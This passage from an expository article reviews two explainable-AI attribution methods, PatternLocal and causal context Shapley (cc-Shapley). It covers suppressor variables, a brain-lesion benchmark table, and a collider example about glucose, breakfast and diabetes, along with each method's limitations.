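Using ỹ instead of the true label keeps the explanation tied to the model. The researchers illustrate this with two independent signals s₁ and s₂ and a distractor d:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, which a model can recover from (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the gradient of this product is (0.5, 2, 1.5), so the suppressor x₃ gets three times as much importance as x₁. Multiplying the gradient by the data's covariance matrix gives (0.5, 2, 0).

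That calculation assumes the covariances near the input are the same as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples spread about equally in every direction, so multiplying by the covariance hardly changes the relative weights and x₃ regains its importance. The neighbourhood therefore has to be large enough to reveal the shared noise but small enough for a linear approximation to work. In the researchers' simulation, x₃ got almost no importance.

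On XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal did better than all the other methods in the XOR and RIGID tasks, except that edge filters did as well or better in RIGID with smoothed noise. However, the researchers tuned the neighbourhood size and other settings on separate images to match the ground truth as closely as possible. They tuned LIME the same way, but people explaining a real model don't have a ground truth to tune against.

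The results were less clear for brain scans with artificial lesions. PatternLocal and LIME scored whole segments of each scan, and the researchers evaluated the maps both in full and with only the scores above 0.9. Lower values are better:

| Method | Distance from lesions, full map | Importance outside lesions, full map | Distance from lesions, top scores | Importance outside lesions, top scores |
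|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 93% | 0.171 | 80% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

With full maps, PatternLocal did worse than Integrated Gradients, Gradient and even the edge filter. With only the top scores, it came closest to the lesions, but Integrated Gradients put a smaller share of importance outside them. The results for Integrated Gradients varied greatly between scans, however. Gjølbye and colleagues consider using only the top scores more realistic because people focus on the most important regions. Even then, most of PatternLocal's importance was outside the lesions, partly because the segments do not follow the lesions' outlines.

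PatternLocal also needs representative training data near the input, with corresponding features in the same place in every example. Brain scans can be aligned this way, but ordinary photographs usually can't.

### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe use causal knowledge instead of covariances. In their breakfast example, 15% of patients have diabetes. Given a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is over 99% for a patient who has not eaten and below 0.1% for one who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates. Conditional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative score, which a reader could take to mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

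The negative association arises because glucose is a collider, a common effect of breakfast and diabetes. If breakfast explains a high reading, diabetes is no longer needed to explain it. Causal context Shapley (cc-Shapley) avoids this by setting the other features through an intervention instead of observing them. For a feature Xⱼ and a set S of other features, it measures

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

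It then averages the result over all possible sets S with the usual Shapley weights. If doctors artificially set a patient's glucose to 125, the reading is not evidence about diabetes, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15% whatever the patient ate. Carbohydrates therefore get zero importance. Glucose keeps its importance, including the benefit of knowing what the patient ate.

The feature being scored is only observed, so glucose can get credit even though it is an effect of diabetes and not a cause. According to Martin and Haufe, two earlier causal versions of Shapley values score both glucose and carbohydrates zero because neither causes diabetes, while a third still gives carbohydrates a negative score.

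cc-Shapley provably gives zero credit to any feature that is unconnected to the label or connected to it only through colliders. It can still credit features that matter only in combination if they cause the label, so it handles the product example, where the strict association rule fails.

The experiments compared cc-Shapley with each feature's association with the label on its own:

- In 3,000 random linear systems with eight features, observing a second feature that acted mainly as a collider often changed the apparent importance of the first. Setting the second feature by intervention did not. An algorithm worked out the causal graphs from the data.
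- In simulated diabetes data, conditional Shapley values gave a high BMI a negative score, as if it protected against the disease. The cc-Shapley score was positive, as medical knowledge would suggest.
- In real data on eight proteins, conditional Shapley values gave one protein, PKC, a mixed or negative score for predicting another, PKA. The cc-Shapley scores preserved PKC's slightly positive association.

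The protein data have no ground truth for importance, so this result shows only that the two methods differ in the way the theory predicts.

cc-Shapley needs a correct causal graph without hidden common causes. It also requires training two models for every feature and every set of other features, and the number of sets doubles with each added feature. It is unsuitable for raw images because a pixel does not represent the same thing in every picture.

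As defined, cc-Shapley also explains the label instead of any particular model, so it would have given the two horse classifiers identical scores even though only one relied on the watermark. Martin and Haufe mention that one could add a model's output to the causal graph as an effect of its inputs. But carbohydrates would then be a direct cause of the output, and cc-Shapley would credit them again.
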